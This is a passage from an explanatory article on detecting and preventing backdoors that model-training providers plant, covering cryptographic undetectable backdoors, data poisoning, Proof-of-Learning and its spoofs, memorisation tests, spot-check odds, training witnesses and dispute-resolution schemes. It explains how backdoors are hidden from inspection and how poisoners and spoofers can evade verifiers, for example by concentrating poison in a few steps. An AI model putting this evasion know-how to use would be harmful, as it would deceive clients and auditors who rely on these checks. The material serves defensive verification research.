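The researchers tested the strength separately on single random layers with 100 inputs. The best of three search algorithms found lists for which Az had a length between 0.03 and 0.13. The provider's z gave a length hundreds of millions of times smaller. To get a length that small, they had to go beyond the range in which the theorem guarantees a small distance. They think detection would still be infeasible there but have not proved it.

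An attacker could use this backdoor against a system that compares embeddings, for example by altering a picture so that the system still treats it as the original. The backdoor would be much less useful to the loan provider, because it does not let the provider choose any refusal and turn it into an approval.

### How far the proofs extend

Few clients order models with a frozen random layer. Ordinary training changes the random initial weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in those weights could survive it. As of December 2026, no one has proved that a backdoor can be hidden from inspection in a large language model trained the standard way.

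Other researchers have tried to get similar guarantees by editing models after training. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added a faint signal to the last layers of trained image classifiers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all three architectures tested and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all tests.

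The team proved that finding the signal under the noise is as hard as sparse PCA. But the proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model with the same kind of noise added, so it does not rule out a test that detects the noise. Eggen and colleagues object that weights with this noise don't arise naturally. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a good detector should accept the honest model with added noise, because it gives the same answers as the original and has no backdoor.

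Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening a direction that a trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. This worked on a ResNet and a vision transformer, two standard types of image model, with little loss of accuracy. No defence they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the backdoor is undetectable.

Another approach is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. The form that cryptographers know how to construct, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that two programs of the same size look alike once scrambled if they give the same output on every input. A backdoored model and an honest one give different outputs on triggered inputs, so scrambling alone is not enough to hide the backdoor.

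Kalavasis and colleagues got around this in 2024 by combining obfuscation with other cryptographic tools, and their construction covers a class of neural networks as well as language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. A client that had ordered an ordinary network would have good reason to reject a model containing such a circuit.

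Draguns and colleagues came closer to a working language model by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Nobody without the secret can efficiently trigger the backdoor, even after reading the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, though, this does not make the backdoor fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

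### Why the random numbers need checking

A provider cannot make a backdoor cryptographically secret by poisoning data alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the attacker's rule for recognising triggers. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model to learn.

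Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When learning the rule required solving a cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which a client will rarely have before an attack. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it means that a cryptographic backdoor must enter the model by another route, such as the random numbers or a direct change to the weights. The table shows what a full replay would find if the verifier used the agreed architecture, code and data but accepted the provider's random numbers.

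| Backdoor | What the provider tampers with | Does the replay expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Architecture and weights | Yes |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random numbers | No |
| Colliding inputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Random numbers in the first layer | No |
| Signal under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Finished weights | Yes |
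| Strengthened direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Finished weights | Yes |

The replay exposes the signature check because the verifier's own model will not contain it. But the replay reproduces the random-number backdoors, just as it reproduces backdoors planted through the provider's data order or software when the verifier accepts them. A cryptographic proof of training has the same gap if it lets the provider choose the random numbers, because the proof would be valid even though the model had a backdoor.

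Goldwasser and colleagues propose three remedies, any of which would close the gap: the client supplies the random numbers, the provider proves that it drew them properly, or several servers generate them jointly. A client that supplies the numbers only needs to send a short seed for a public random number generator. In joint generation, each server commits to a random number and reveals it once all the others have committed. The combined result is random if at least one server is honest, because no server can choose its number after seeing the others.

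Even a seed chosen by the provider would block these backdoors, as long as the public generator produces all the numbers. In the looser version that Collins and colleagues built, an honest random feature has about a one in five chance of being close enough to a half-integer. The chance that all 1,200 features meet the condition for a given key is about 1 in 10⁸³⁹, so trying different seeds would be hopeless. But a provider that can try many seeds might find one that meets some weaker condition that still benefits it, so it is safer not to let the provider choose. Choi and colleagues proposed a seed protocol for use with training records.

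The client also has to confirm that the provider used the agreed numbers. For a frozen random layer, the client can do this easily by generating the layer from the seed and comparing it with the delivered one, without repeating any training. In an ordinary network, training overwrites the initial weights, so the verifier has to check the initial checkpoint against the seed and then verify the training that followed. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that proving this cryptographically would take the provider considerably more computation than the training itself.

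### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client that cannot verify the training could try to disable any backdoor the model might contain. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Further training, the obvious method, does not remove the signature backdoor in its most natural forms. The signature check, like the silent neurons in Hong and colleagues' edited models, never activates on ordinary data, so training does not change it.

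Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2022 that a provider can make any network immune to further training. The provider puts three copies of the network side by side and takes the majority vote of their outputs. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote and the loss stay the same and every gradient is zero. The construction uses units with yes-or-no outputs, and a client would probably get suspicious when fine-tuning had no effect. It is not known whether the random-feature backdoors can survive further training.

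Another method is randomised smoothing, in which the client adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's outputs. An attacker's changes to the input then have little effect if they are much smaller than the noise. The client has to know roughly how large those changes will be, and a provider that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger ones. Adding more noise eventually makes the model useless.

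Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe another way to defeat smoothing. The provider can make the model give the wrong answer for every input close to a chosen one, so the average of those answers is wrong too. This does not noticeably affect overall accuracy.

Their own method never runs the model on the suspicious input or its neighbours. Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of an applicant's details, so that it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of possible applications. To score an application, the client picks two random applications on a line through it. If these are 2 and 5 units away in the same direction and the model scores them 14 and 20, the score rises by 2 per unit, and the original application should score 10. The client repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The sampling method ensures that each application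 sent to the model looks like an ordinary random one. A model that is accurate on average will score most of these correctly, even if it would have scored the original application wrongly.

The drawback is a loss of accuracy. When applications have many details, the two random points usually lie far from the point of interest and fairly close to each other, so small errors in their scores become large errors in the estimate. With n details, the basic method needs a model whose scores are usually 20n times as accurate as the final answer, which is 1,000 times for 50 details. A refined version loses less accuracy if the errors in the true labels are random.

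The researchers extend the method to polynomials. They also replace the entire model when the correct answers come mainly from a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain those patterns, so the client can find them by querying the provider's model. The client then uses its own labelled data to measure how much each pattern matters and builds a new model from the results. The provider's choice of model has essentially no influence on the new one.

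All of these guarantees require the client to know what kind of rule produces the correct answers and how the inputs are distributed. A bank might know this for a simple credit score, but nobody knows such a rule for recognising photographs or writing text. The method therefore does not yet apply to the models that clients are most likely to outsource.

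## Training records and spot checks

Few clients know enough about the correct answers to disable a backdoor without finding it. They can instead use a training record to check how the provider made the model. The record contains the data order, settings, seeds and checkpoints, which the provider keeps as evidence. Repeating the whole run takes as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to check the record by repeating only a small part of the run.

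### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the scheme on which later ones build. While training, the provider saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also notes which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples and the settings it used. The verifier then works through the record as follows:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the provider claims they are random, a statistical test compares their values with the distribution they should come from. If they come from an earlier model, that model needs a record of its own.
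2. For each pass through the data, it measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks out the few largest moves.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of these moves, repeats the k training steps on the listed examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The verifier accepts a replayed stretch if

distance between replayed and recorded weights ≤ δ,

where the tolerance δ allows for numerical drift. It concentrates on large moves because honest training usually changes the weights a little at a time, while a cheat who strings unrelated checkpoints together leaves a jump.

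The replayed stretches have to be fairly short. Jia's team trained image classifiers for 78,000 steps and measured how far a replayed model drifted from the original, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. The drift was about 0.1% after replaying a single step. It was about 96% after replaying the whole run on CIFAR-10, even with the same starting weights and order of examples, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data kept the drift well below this level, and many developers already save checkpoints that often.

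### Why a poisoner is a harder opponent

The scheme was meant to settle ownership disputes, in which a thief and the true owner both claim to have trained a model, and to check workers in distributed training, who might return made-up updates. In both cases the cheat wants to avoid work, and Jia's team counted a false record as a successful attack only if producing it took less work than honest training.

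A provider that wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to spend more than honest training would cost. It could train one model honestly and another on poisoned data, then look for a way to present the honest model's training record as the poisoned model's. It also has the seeds, the data order and every intermediate checkpoint, which a thief who copied only the final weights would lack.

A poisoner also has much less to hide than a trainer who skips half the work and has to invent half the record, because the poisoner can carry out nearly every step as agreed. Replaying the steps that changed the weights most does little to catch poisoning, because a step on a poisoned batch need not change the weights more than an ordinary step.

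The simplest attack would be to list the poisoned examples openly in the training record. Proof-of-Learning lets whoever trains the model choose the data, so a record that includes the loan applications ending in 37 would pass. A client that supplied the data can prevent this by comparing the hashes in the record with those of its own files.

### How researchers fooled the scheme

A spoof is a false training record that passes verification. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced the first spoofs for this scheme. They exploited the verifier's tolerance, which allows any result within δ of the recorded weights. They also had some choice of starting weights, because very different sets of weights can pass a test for looking random. Finally, they could change the training examples by amounts too small to see until the examples fitted the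 record they wanted. Making the spoofs took less time than honest training, even when the cheat used the slowest of four types of GPU and the honest trainer used the fastest.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven designers of the original scheme, re-examined these attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that Zhang's spoofs relied on generous settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. On the harder of two image sets, the attack failed when they cut both numbers by a factor of ten.

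But Fang's team also found spoofs that needed far less computation and did not depend on such settings. One kind relies on δ staying the same throughout the run. If every move in a false record is much smaller than δ, the replayed and recorded weights can agree to within δ even though no real training took place. This worked even against a verifier that replayed every step. The other kind exploits the verifier's predictable choice of what to replay. A cheat who knows that the verifier will replay the five largest moves in each pass can compute those honestly and invent the rest.

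Choosing the stretches at random removes the second weakness. To address the first, the researchers tried a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the move, which stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and concluded that nobody can currently prove a scheme of this kind secure, because the proof would depend on unsolved questions about how neural networks learn.

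More encouragingly, they failed to construct a genuine training run that ended at someone else's final weights and took less computation than the original, whether they reordered the examples or invented new ones. The spoofs that did succeed all contained steps that real training would not have produced, so a stricter comparison could in principle expose them. Fang's team also recommended that the provider commit to all of its data before verification and timestamp the record.

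### Committing to the seed and the order

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up a stricter version of the problem, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The provider has to show which data produced the model, and the check should work even against a cheat who spends more than honest training would cost. They divide the task into two requirements:

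- **Uniqueness:** the provider cannot find a second data set that would honestly lead to the same final weights.
- **Faithfulness:** if the checkpoints did not come from training on the declared data, the verifier can detect it.

For uniqueness, they take away the provider's control over the starting weights and the order of the examples. Both come from a seed s that depends on the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

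Here H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The provider chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run the same data with different seeds. Public generators turn the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order are held out of training, so the provider does not choose the held-out set either.

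If the loan provider changes a single amount from 5,000 to 5,037, the hash of that application changes. This changes s, which changes every initial weight and the position of every example. The provider has to finalize all the data before it can learn the weights at any step. It therefore can't tailor an example to push the weights in a particular direction at a particular step, as the known spoofs and the data-ordering attacks require.

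The provider can still choose among about 4.3 billion seeds by varying r, but a client could prevent this by choosing r itself once the data is fixed. The method also needs the complete data set in advance. If data arrives in large instalments, the provider can compute a new seed for each, but the method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples during training.

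### The memorisation test

Faithfulness is harder to check cheaply. A provider could invent some of the checkpoints and hope that the verifier replays others. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a test cheap enough to run on every stretch, and found one in the way models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

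M is positive when the model does better on d than on comparable examples it has never seen. The test looks at how much M rises over the stretch in which the provider claims to have used d:

ΔM = M(d, checkpoint after the stretch) − M(d, checkpoint before it).

If the average held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98 while the loss on d falls from 3.05 to 2.90, M rises from −0.05 to 0.08, so ΔM is 0.13. The model has improved much more on d than on text in general, which suggests that it trained on d during that stretch.

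The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the data used between two checkpoints was highest at the second checkpoint and then slowly faded. They found the same pattern in three sizes of Pythia, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. It weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but was still visible in the last few checkpoints of the larger model.

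A verifier can use this effect to check the order of the data. It calculates the median ΔM for examples from the whole run. If the provider lied about which examples belong to a stretch, about half of the listed ones should be above the median. If 65 out of 100 are above it, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 0.2%. The test can show which stretch an example belongs to, but the verifier has to replay the steps to determine its exact position within the stretch.

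A similar calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the data the provider could have skipped. Skipped examples would behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them would have a ΔM in the lowest tenth of the held-out values. If only 1% of a stretch's listed examples fall that low, the provider can have skipped at most about a tenth of them. On GPT-2, this estimate distinguished complete stretches from those with 5% of the data missing, but it gave no useful limit for the smallest Pythia model.

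The memorisation test also detected two kinds of false record that simpler checks can miss. In one, the provider joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another, so the later checkpoints show no trace of the data from before the join. In the other, the provider fills the gap between two real checkpoints with averages of them. The accuracy curve can then be perfectly smooth, but the invented checkpoints show no new memorisation of the data they were supposedly trained on.

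These tests need only a small sample of the data. For each stretch, the verifier computes the loss on 1% of the listed examples at two checkpoints, and on two other samples of the same size at one checkpoint each. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the tests take about 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3%, of the compute used for training. This figure excludes replays. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so replaying one would add 5.6%.

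### Data that the provider does not declare

The memorisation test can miss undeclared data if the provider also trains on everything it declared, because the verifier cannot measure memorisation of examples it does not know about. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding data to one stretch of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The memorisation test detected neither addition.

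Replaying the stretch revealed the extra data, because the result was further from the recorded checkpoint than honest repeats were from each other. The additions also made the weights move unusually far during that stretch, which may help the verifier choose where to look. But a provider could avoid this unusual movement by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, or hide it by adding the same amount of data to every stretch. The verifier therefore replays some randomly chosen stretches as well as the suspicious ones.

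Backdoors can need far less data than the experiment used. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million. In the work of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor. They contained about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of one stretch. It is unclear whether a verifier could distinguish such a small addition from numerical drift, even if they happened to replay the right stretch.

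Choi and colleagues write that a verifier who does much less work than the original training will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. They also say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. The method is mainly useful for catching large lies, such as when a provider trained on a different data set or did much less training than it claimed.

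### How many steps to replay

It is easy to calculate how likely a spot check is to miss a small amount of tampering. Suppose the provider has committed to its record, and the verifier then replays each step with probability q. If the provider tampered with j steps, and the verifier always recognises tampering when it replays the step, then

probability that the cheat escapes = (1 − q)^j.

To catch the cheat with 95% probability, the verifier needs q = 1 − 0.05^(1/j), which is close to 3/j when j is large.

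| Steps tampered with (j) | Chance of escape at q = 1% | q needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 250 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

A spot check of 1% of steps is therefore good at catching a provider that skips a fifth of a long run, but it is less likely to catch a poisoner when the poison occupies fewer steps. A provider that spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 batches has a 92% chance of being caught. If it puts five in each batch, the poison occupies 50 steps and the chance falls to 39%.

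A provider can probably concentrate poisoned examples only so much, since Souly and colleagues found that backdoors needed more examples when batches were densely poisoned. But the data-ordering backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues often worked within five batches. A spot check of 1% of training steps misses cheating confined to five steps 95% of the time, and editing the weights takes only one step.

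For the same amount of replayed training, many short stretches are more likely to catch concentrated poisoning than a few long ones. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and the provider puts 250 poisoned steps between two consecutive checkpoints. A verifier that replays 1% of the run by picking one of the 100 stretches at random will miss the poisoning 99% of the time. If it could instead replay 1,000 individual steps chosen at random from the whole run, it would miss the poisoning only 8% of the time.

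Replaying individual steps requires the weights from before and after each one. A model with 2 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take about 800 terabytes, even without the extra numbers that most optimisers store.

A client with a short fine-tuning run can check more of it. If the run lasts only 1,000 steps, replaying 6% means repeating 60 steps, and the client may be able to replay all 1,000. Even a low detection rate may deter a provider with many clients. If the provider tampered with one step for each of 100 clients, and each client replayed 1% of the steps, it would have only a 37% chance of never being caught. The deterrent is much weaker for a provider that wants to attack one particular client.

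### A record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a way to record every training step without storing every checkpoint. The goal is to let researchers prove how they trained a model without making reviewers repeat the training.

A program on the provider's machine writes an entry for each training step. The entry contains short fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and the optimiser's stored numbers before and after the step. Once the entry is written, the program uses a hash of it to make a pseudo-random draw, which decides whether to replay the step. To replay a step, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again, and compares the results. In the main experiments, it replayed 1% of steps.

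Each entry also includes the hash of the one before it, which makes the record a hash chain. If the provider later altered entry 500, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 501. The program signs each entry with a key it uses only once. The provider also can't keep restarting until the draw misses its tampered steps, because every run has its own one-time number and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

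The client checks the finished chain and the replay results, but does not have to train anything itself. Liu and Sharma ran this check on a single processor core. The chain also contains hashes of every short passage in the declared training data, so the client can look up whether a particular text appears there.

### A projection that reveals small edits

The fingerprint of the weights must be quick to compute, and the client must be able to recompute it from the delivered model. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q. This projection turns each row of n weights into a much shorter row of l numbers, each of which mixes all n weights in different proportions.

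Changing a row of weights by δ changes its projection by δQ, so the edit stays hidden only if δQ = 0. This gives l equations, and if the edit touches l weights or fewer, the only solution is almost surely δ = 0. A hidden edit must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. With rows of 4,096 weights and l = 41, for example, any edit to 41 or fewer weights in a row would change the projection. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds its results and might miss an extremely small change.

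The projection is most useful against a provider that edits the weights between two steps. The weights at the start of the next step then do not match those at the end of the last one, so the program can detect the edit without replaying either step. But if the provider presents the edited weights as the result of a training step, the weights will match. Only a replay of that step can expose the edit, and a program that replays 1% of steps will usually miss it.

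Liu and Sharma also tried to defeat their own projection by adjusting the weights of a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour on chosen texts while keeping the projection the same. The projection still detected every altered model in the test. Trying to shrink the visible change also limited how much they could alter the model's behaviour without damaging it on ordinary text.

### Cost and guarantees

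With recording, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a ten-day run would take up to 11.9 days. This overhead is higher than the 1.3% for the memorisation tests, but it includes the replays, and the client does not need its own GPUs.

Liu and Sharma ran tests in which they added, removed or replaced training data. A 1% replay rate caught the tampering almost every time at the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning, but the memorisation test often missed added data. However, the tampering was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easiest for a spot check to catch. A provider that concentrated its poison in a few steps would be much more likely to escape detection.

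They also prove two bounds on how often a dishonest provider can succeed. If a record contains at least k false steps, then, apart from the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography,

probability of acceptance ≤ (1 − p × g/N)^k.

Here p is the probability of replaying a step, N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights a change can alter without the projection detecting it. For p = 1%, N = 2.02 billion and g = 100, each false step reduces the bound by about one part in two billion. After a million false steps the bound would still be above 99.9%, so the general bound guarantees almost nothing for a model of this size.

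The bound is so weak because it assumes the provider hides every change from the projection and leaves the optimiser's numbers correct. The program can then detect a false step only by checking one randomly chosen weight out of billions. Training on different data would normally change the optimiser's numbers as well, and a replay compares all of them. For that kind of cheating, the same proof limits the chance of escaping detection to 1 − p per step, which gives the (1 − q)^j of the earlier calculation.

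The second bound limits the chance that the client accepts final weights that do not match the training record. If every step in the record is genuine, this chance is negligible, because a provider that trained one model honestly and delivered another with the first model's record would have to break the hash function.

Neither bound establishes that the declared training was safe. The program checks that each step followed the declared update, but the client may see only a hash of the code. A hidden second loss like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's would therefore pass unless the client writes or reads the code and confirms that its hash matches the one in the record. The client also has to check the starting weights, since the scheme does not look for a backdoor in a base model.

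### Trusting a program on the provider's machine

All of this depends on a program running on hardware that the provider controls. The program holds the signing keys, selects which steps to replay and reports whether they matched. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume that a cryptographic proof shows the program ran correctly. Such proofs are slow, so the working version uses an obfuscated program. Liu and Sharma state that they assume the provider cannot copy, alter or imitate this program.

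That is a lot to assume about a provider who owns the machine and can study the program for as long as they like. Part of the checking code runs in the same Python process as the provider's code, with safeguards that the researchers describe as best-effort. They did not commission a full security audit, but they gave Kimi K3, an AI model, a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence, because a provider could spend months on the problem and use several stronger models.

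A provider that extracted the keys could sign any record, and neither bound would apply. A client that repeats the chosen steps on its own hardware does not rely on the keys staying secret. But the client needs suitable GPUs and the saved state for each of those steps, and it has to decide whether a small difference comes from tampering or rounding.

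## Exact re-execution and the settling of disputes

If an honest repeat of the training always produced exactly the same weights, a verifier would not have to distinguish tampering from rounding error. Any difference, even in the last digit, would mean that someone had departed from the agreement. Several research teams have made training repeatable to the last bit on different hardware, and have worked out how to settle disputes when two parties' results still differ.

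### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Because each addition involves rounding, the order of the additions can change the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show this with three 16-bit numbers:

(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

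In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −65503. At that size the 16-bit format can store only every 32nd whole number, so the computer rounds the result back to −65504 and the 1 disappears.

Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, and each number it produces may be a sum of thousands of products. A GPU divides such a sum among many small processors working in parallel. GPU types differ in how many of these processors they have and how they access memory, so they add the products in different orders and can get different results. Badash and colleagues gave two of Nvidia's GPUs the same sum of four products, whose correct value is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

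Different types of GPU can generate different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that five GPU types generated identical numbers from one seed when producing up to 40,960 at a time, but at 40,961 one of the five generated different numbers.

Standard training software has settings that make a run repeatable on one type of GPU. A verifier with the same type of GPU can often use them to reproduce the provider's results exactly, but needing matching hardware limits who can check the work.

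### Why a tolerance leaves room for an attacker

A verifier can instead accept small differences, but spoofs of Proof-of-Learning exploited that tolerance. Small differences can also add up. Suppose a verifier replays all 1,000 stretches of a run, each from the provider's own checkpoint, and accepts any result within a distance δ of the provider's. A provider that pushes the weights by just under δ in the same direction in every stretch could in principle move them by almost 1,000δ without failing a check.

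*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an attacker can change the output of a finished model run by a provider by altering the results of individual operations while staying within the permitted error. When the limit was the worst-case rounding error, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, changed the output and passed the check. None passed when the researchers instead based the limits on differences they had measured between four GPU types, which made the limits 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models.

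A tight allowance for differences can therefore work well against known attacks. But the compiler backdoor of Chen and colleagues depended on differences of about one part in a million, so it is hard to set a threshold below which differences are harmless, and requiring exact agreement removes the need to set one.

### Rounding logs

In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the provider and the auditor both compute in higher precision than the client's model needs, for example 64 bits for a 32-bit model. After each layer, they round the results to 32 bits. Numerical drift begins in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes it before it builds up.

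Rounding fails when a result falls close to the boundary between rounding up and down. Suppose both parties round to three decimal places. If the provider's GPU gives 0.1234999 and the auditor's gives 0.1235001, the provider rounds to 0.123 and the auditor to 0.124. Rounding has made the difference 5,000 times larger, and the next layers will spread it.

The provider therefore keeps a rounding log, a record of which way it rounded, and the auditor corrects its own rounding to match. But the auditor must not copy every decision. If the provider gets 0.1230001 and the auditor gets 0.1229999, the provider should round down to 0.123 and the auditor should round up to 0.123. If the auditor copied "down", it would get 0.122. To prevent this, the provider logs a direction only if its result is further than a set threshold from the rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

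Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The provider's and auditor's final weights matched exactly in every case. When the auditor rounded without using the log, the two runs diverged.

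| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Provider's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |

Storage is the main drawback. At 96 megabytes per step, the logs for the ResNet-50 run's roughly 78,000 steps come to 7.5 terabytes. The auditor used only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries for each step, but the provider has to save them all because it can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need. Even so, for GPT-2, saving the full weights at every step would take more than 140 times as much space as the log.

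The log also gives a dishonest provider a little influence. If the provider knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the results that fall near a rounding boundary and choose how both parties round them. With n such results, it can choose among 2ⁿ models. The researchers argue that this is too little to plant a backdoor of the provider's choice, because all of those models come from the agreed data and settings. They also found that the weights of two models trained on different GPUs were about 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in different orders. An auditor can also watch for an unusual number of corrections. Still, 25 choices per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run, and the researchers leave open what an attacker could achieve with them.

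### The dispute game

If the auditor's weights differ from the provider's, the client still doesn't know which of them is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues settle this with a game that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. It needs a judge, who can be anyone able to run a small piece of the training:

1. During training, the provider hashes its checkpoints, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and hands over the root.
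2. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the two roots match, the provider passes.
3. If they don't match, the two parties compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If those differ, the first disagreement is in the first half. If they match, it is in the second. The parties split that half in two and continue until they reach a checkpoint on which they disagree, directly after one on which they agree.
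4. The judge loads the agreed checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and sees whose hash matches the result.

In a run of a million steps, each with its own hash, the provider might slip a loan application ending in 37 into step 700,001. The hashes for steps 1 to 500,000 match, so the parties search the second half. The hashes for steps 500,001 to 750,000 differ, and those for 500,001 to 625,000 match. Each round halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so after 20 rounds only step 700,001 is left. The judge repeats that step on the client's data and gets the auditor's result.

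The game also protects an honest provider, because an auditor who lies or makes a mistake loses in the same way. A provider that refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit. But the game finds only the first departure from the agreement. That departure changes every later checkpoint, so the client learns that the provider cheated but not how much.

The client can appoint several auditors, and only one has to be honest. The honest one will raise a dispute, and the judge can decide it without trusting anybody. If all the auditors are dishonest or careless, nobody raises a dispute and the model passes.

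Srivastava and colleagues expect a client to call an auditor after noticing suspicious behaviour. This is a weakness against backdoors, because a client who never uses the trigger will see nothing suspicious. Auditing some runs at random would be safer.

### Several providers and a referee

Gensyn's Verde, from 2025, does not need a trusted auditor. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong. The referee's work is light enough for the client to do. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this arrangement, which they called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs in 2013.

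Verde first finds the training step at which the providers diverged. Hashing a large model after every step would be slow (about 15 seconds per hash for a model with 8 billion parameters), so the providers save only a limited number of checkpoints, say 100. The referee compares these and finds the first stretch of training where the providers' final checkpoints differ. The providers rerun that stretch, saving 100 checkpoints within it, and so on. Three rounds are enough for a million (100³) steps. The extra training is 1/100 + 1/100² + 1/100³, or just over 1% of the run, but the checkpoints for the 8-billion-parameter model need a few terabytes of storage. With 20 checkpoints per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes and the extra training rises to just over 5%.

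A single step of a large model may still be too much for the referee. Verde therefore breaks the step into operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and has each provider hash everything that goes into and comes out of each one. The referee looks for the first operation on which the hashes differ and resolves the dispute in one of three ways:

- If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's description of the model. This would expose a provider that openly added Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's second loss.
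- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks each to show that its version belongs to the agreed checkpoint or to the output of an earlier operation. Only the honest provider can do so.
- If they agree on the operation and the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Gensyn guarantees that the client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. Suppose five providers return five different models and only one followed the instructions. The referee will reject the other four, whereas a majority vote would have been useless. But if all five are dishonest, the referee will reject four and accept the fifth. If all five agree to return the same backdoored model, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

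Adding providers helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. Gensyn warns against choosing providers that might collude or that rent machines from the same data centre. Shared software is a similar risk, because if an attacker has altered a library that every provider uses, honest providers will all return the same backdoored model.

### Reproducible operators

Verde removes numerical drift by controlling the order of additions. Gensyn's library, RepOps, contains versions of common operations that add in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can still compute the output numbers in parallel, but it must add up the products for each one in a fixed sequence. The provider doesn't need a rounding log or higher precision.

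The GPU can't use its fastest method, so training takes longer:

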